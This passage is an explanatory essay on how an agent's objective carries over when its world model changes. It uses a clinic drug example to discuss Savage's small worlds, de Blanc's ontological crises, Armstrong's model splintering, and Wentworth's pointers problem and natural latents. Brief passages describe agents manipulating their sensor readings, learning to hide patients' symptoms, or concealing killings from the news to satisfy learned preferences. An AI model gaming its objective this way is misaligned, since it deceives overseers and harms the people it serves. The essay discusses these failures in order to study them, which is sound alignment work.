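These rates produce the totals in the first table. Suppose the doctors care only about infection, so *w* is 0. Relieving a patient's symptoms is then worth 0.8 with strain X, 0.2 with strain Y and 0.5 on average. An agent that valued every relief at 0.5 would value A at 0.36 and B at 0.30, and choose A. The true values are 0.325 and 0.39, so B is better. To reach the true values while still valuing every relief at 0.5, the agent would have to act as if 80% of patients had strain X, when only half do. An agent that learns its probabilities from records has no reason to distort them this way.

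Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled like this, but he couldn't find a practical way to check the condition without describing the grand world, and he took that as a reason for caution. The condition seems safe to assume in a lottery, because the numbers drawn don't affect what a car is worth to the winner. His analysis also suggests asking the clinic's doctors whether, if two patients differed only in their strain, they would rather relieve the symptoms of one than the other. If they would, "cured" must cover outcomes of different value.

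The agent could also value the coarse outcome separately for each drug. A symptom-free patient is then worth 0.45 after A (32.5/72.5) and 0.65 after B (39/60), and these values give the right ranking. But the agent needs the finer outcomes to calculate these values.

*Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* cites the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 book for the view that agents who don't know which consequence an act has in a given state have divided their problem incorrectly. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also faulted David Lewis's version of causal decision theory for not applying to the small-world decisions people actually face. An agent smaller than its world can never divide its problems finely enough to know every consequence, so it needs a theory that applies to small-world decisions.

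Other writers gave up the idea that a good small world must match a grand one. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that considering more details can change the choice, and proposes enlarging the small world over time. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) emphasizes that people construct small worlds. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a game of chance, which may or may not be convincing. A gambler knows what each prize is worth, so the comparison isn't convincing in the clinic until somebody chooses *w*.

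### Carrying an objective over to a new model

An agent that replaces its model faces this problem all at once. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

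Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world outside the agent, and because the agent might manipulate the readings.

His alternative is to match states by how they behave. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, where each action leads to new states with certain probabilities and each state produces certain observations. The method looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one in the other direction. It scores a pair of maps as follows:

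1. Translate a state of the new model into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare the observations that the two models predict.

The method chooses the maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to.

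De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have had a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

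De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it wouldn't cover a clinic that acquires a new blood test. In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical questions remained open. Another saw no clear reason for using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

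A more basic problem is that similar behavior doesn't imply similar value. If infected patients without symptoms behave much like healthy ones, the method will match both with the old state "cured" and set *w* close to 1. If the infected patients often relapse, it may match them partly with "ill" and set *w* lower. Either way, *w* doesn't depend on how much the doctors care about infection.

One objection is that many agents would never have such a crisis. If designers write an agent's prior and utility function in a single vocabulary, the agent can't abandon that vocabulary. It will either grow more confused as evidence accumulates or, if its prior is flexible enough, describe the new facts in the old terms. The clinic's agent might record every relapse as a new illness and keep counting cures. Its objective would always be well defined but might no longer match what the doctors wanted.

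This objection makes detection harder. When an agent switches models, it may find that its objective has no value for some new state, and can stop there. If it keeps its vocabulary, it gets no such signal and needs another source of warning.

### When features that used to agree come apart

Stuart Armstrong proposes one possible source of warnings. He calls it model splintering when an agent moves to a new model in which its old concepts, or a reward based on them, no longer clearly apply. He represents a model as a set of features, the environments in which the model is valid, and the probabilities that connect the features. A finer model covers all the old environments and makes predictions that are at least as good.

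A reward for the finer model has to agree with the old reward in every situation the old model covered, and usually many rewards do. Suppose an agent earns a point for each red object, and in training every red object is also a smooth cube, while every blue object is a furry egg. "Count the red objects", "count the cubes" and "count the smooth objects" all fit the training data. If the agent then finds a furry red cube, the first two rewards give it a point and the third doesn't. Armstrong says a reward has splintered when several natural extensions of it fit the old data but disagree in new situations like this.

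A new feature doesn't always cause this. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish purple but are still smooth, the reward can count both colors as red. Suppose that with the clinic's older drugs, 99% of the patients who lost their symptoms also lost the infection. "Free of symptoms" and "free of disease" would have been nearly interchangeable. With drug A, only 45% of symptom-free patients are free of infection. Out of ten such patients, five or six would typically still be infected, compared with one in a hundred on the older drugs. As long as the agent recorded both symptoms and infection, it could therefore detect the split between them long before it had a precise estimate of either drug's effects.

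Armstrong advises comparing each new model with the original training data, not just the previous model. Suppose the agent first described patients only by their symptoms, so it adopted "free of symptoms" as its objective. This objective would still seem clear after the blood test let the agent detect infection. The ambiguity is visible only in the original cases, where the patients doctors called cured had neither symptoms nor infection.

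When a reward splinters, the agent can ask for feedback or become more cautious. For example, it could judge each drug by its worst result under any plausible reading of the objective. If *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, this rule would choose B, which is worth at least 39 full recoveries per hundred patients, while A could be worth as few as 32.5. Armstrong suggests using splintering to decide when a quantilizer or a pessimistic agent should be more careful, since those methods don't provide a good measure of this themselves.

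The weak point is the word "natural". Without some restriction on the candidates, every reward would splinter constantly, because "count every red object except this one" also fits the training data if that object wasn't in it. Armstrong restricts the candidates to simple ones, but he doesn't say precisely how to measure simplicity or how much disagreement matters.

Splintering also differs from meeting an unfamiliar input. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though its features stay the same. The clinic's objective, however, can splinter over familiar patients when a new test describes them in more detail, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs could miss this.

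### Objectives that refer to someone else's model

If the agent works for people, their objective may also depend on a model other than the agent's own. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. He argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on latent variables, which a model infers but doesn't observe directly. For instance, people care whether others are happy, not just whether they look happy. People also want that happiness to exist in the world, not only in their own estimates.

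An AI that learns from people's judgments can confuse how things look with how they are. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks which worlds they prefer. They rank worlds low when the pictures show news of mass graves. The AI may conclude that killings are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news. Similarly, an agent that learned from doctors' judgments of who looked cured might learn to hide symptoms. Asking people to rank actions instead helps only if they can predict the results, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit the models of premodern people.

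Some latent variables may not correspond to anything real. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do once it knows there are none. Using the person's model would give the AI wrong predictions, but in a better model the person's values might be undefined. One response is that no general rule for matching models can settle this, because people have preferences about how to revise their values when they learn they were wrong.

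### Variables that different models share

Translation would be easier if good models of the same world tended to use the same variables. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds will converge on the same high-level summaries of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Wentworth and Lorell also prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that a variable in its own model exists in another agent's model.

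Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ provide no further information about each other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural. Any sizable region of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no information about those of a distant one.

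Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's variable is natural and the second agent's variable also meets the mediation condition, the second variable determines the first. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through a mediating variable, and redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain the natural variable. No weaker condition provides the same guarantee, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so the first agent's variable has to be recoverable from each. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another proof of the central theorem.

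The result also holds approximately. If either part alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the variable, and mediation is exact, then the other agent's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. In the original clinic, a patient's gene has 0.81 bits of uncertainty before treatment. Suppose X₁ records the results of ten courses of drug A and X₂ the results of ten more. Either set alone leaves about 0.013 bits, so any model that fully explains the connection between them must leave at most about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the gene. With only one course in each part, the bound is 0.99 bits, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the original 0.81.

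Natural latents therefore help most where an agent has repeated evidence of a distinction. They don't always exist, and an exact one requires a quantity that always has the same value whichever part of the observations it is inferred from, and that accounts for all of the connection between the two parts. The agents must also divide their observations the same way and make the same predictions about them, but they may disagree about everything else.

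*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis that minds will converge. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that what a system learns depends on its scale and its instruments. On this view, today's AI systems resemble each other because they learn from data about the human-scale world, collected with human instruments and interpreted through human theories. This argument doesn't affect the theorem, but it weakens the evidence that a very different system would share our concepts.

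Even a perfect translation would leave part of the clinic's problem unsolved. If a patient's health next month and next year both reveal whether the infection is gone, "free of disease" may be a natural latent that the doctors and the agent share. The agent could then understand exactly what the doctors meant by the phrase. But it still wouldn't know *w*, because the doctors might also value a year without symptoms.

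### Testing a model when the objective is incomplete

Forecast checks, Markov tests and detectors for unfamiliar inputs don't need an objective, so they still work. They can show that "cured" covers patients with different futures, but not whether the difference matters.

Tests based on rewards are less reliable here. If every symptom-free patient earns the agent 1 point, the rewards, like the model, don't distinguish patients who are still infected from those who aren't. U-Tree or the λ-discrepancy might detect the infection if it led to relapses that reduced later rewards. If the infection caused only harm that the clinic doesn't count, these tests would miss it however much data the agent collected.

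Aliasing regret has no single value until somebody specifies the objective, but an agent can calculate its loss under each plausible reading of that objective. If the clinic's agent gives everyone A, it loses 6.5 − 19*w* full recoveries per hundred patients when *w* is below 0.34, and nothing when *w* is higher. If the doctors are sure that *w* is at least 0.5, they don't need to choose an exact figure. The agent also doesn't need to ask about *w* if one drug produces more full recoveries than another and leaves no more patients ill, since that drug is better for every *w* between 0 and 1.

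The agent should ask when plausible readings favor different actions and the possible loss outweighs the effort of asking. If every *w* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the agent's best guess is A, and learning *w* is worth about 1.1 full recoveries per hundred patients. Asking is worthwhile even if it takes a long discussion, because one answer would apply to every future patient, whereas the clinic has to test each patient's gene separately.

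The agent should describe the finer outcomes to the doctors, because if it asked which drug cures more people, their answer would be ambiguous too. It can ask whether they prefer A, which leaves 19 more people per hundred without symptoms but still infected, or B, with which 6.5 more people per hundred recover fully.

The doctors may not have an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. His example of a splintered concept is honor, which has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity and revenge, among other things. Many people who valued honor probably thought of it as one thing. If they had asked an agent to "increase honor", they would have had to decide what to count as honor, and the agent could not have learned the answer by asking more questions before they decided. If the doctors are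 in this position, the agent can explain what each choice of *w* would lead to and use a cautious rule until they decide.
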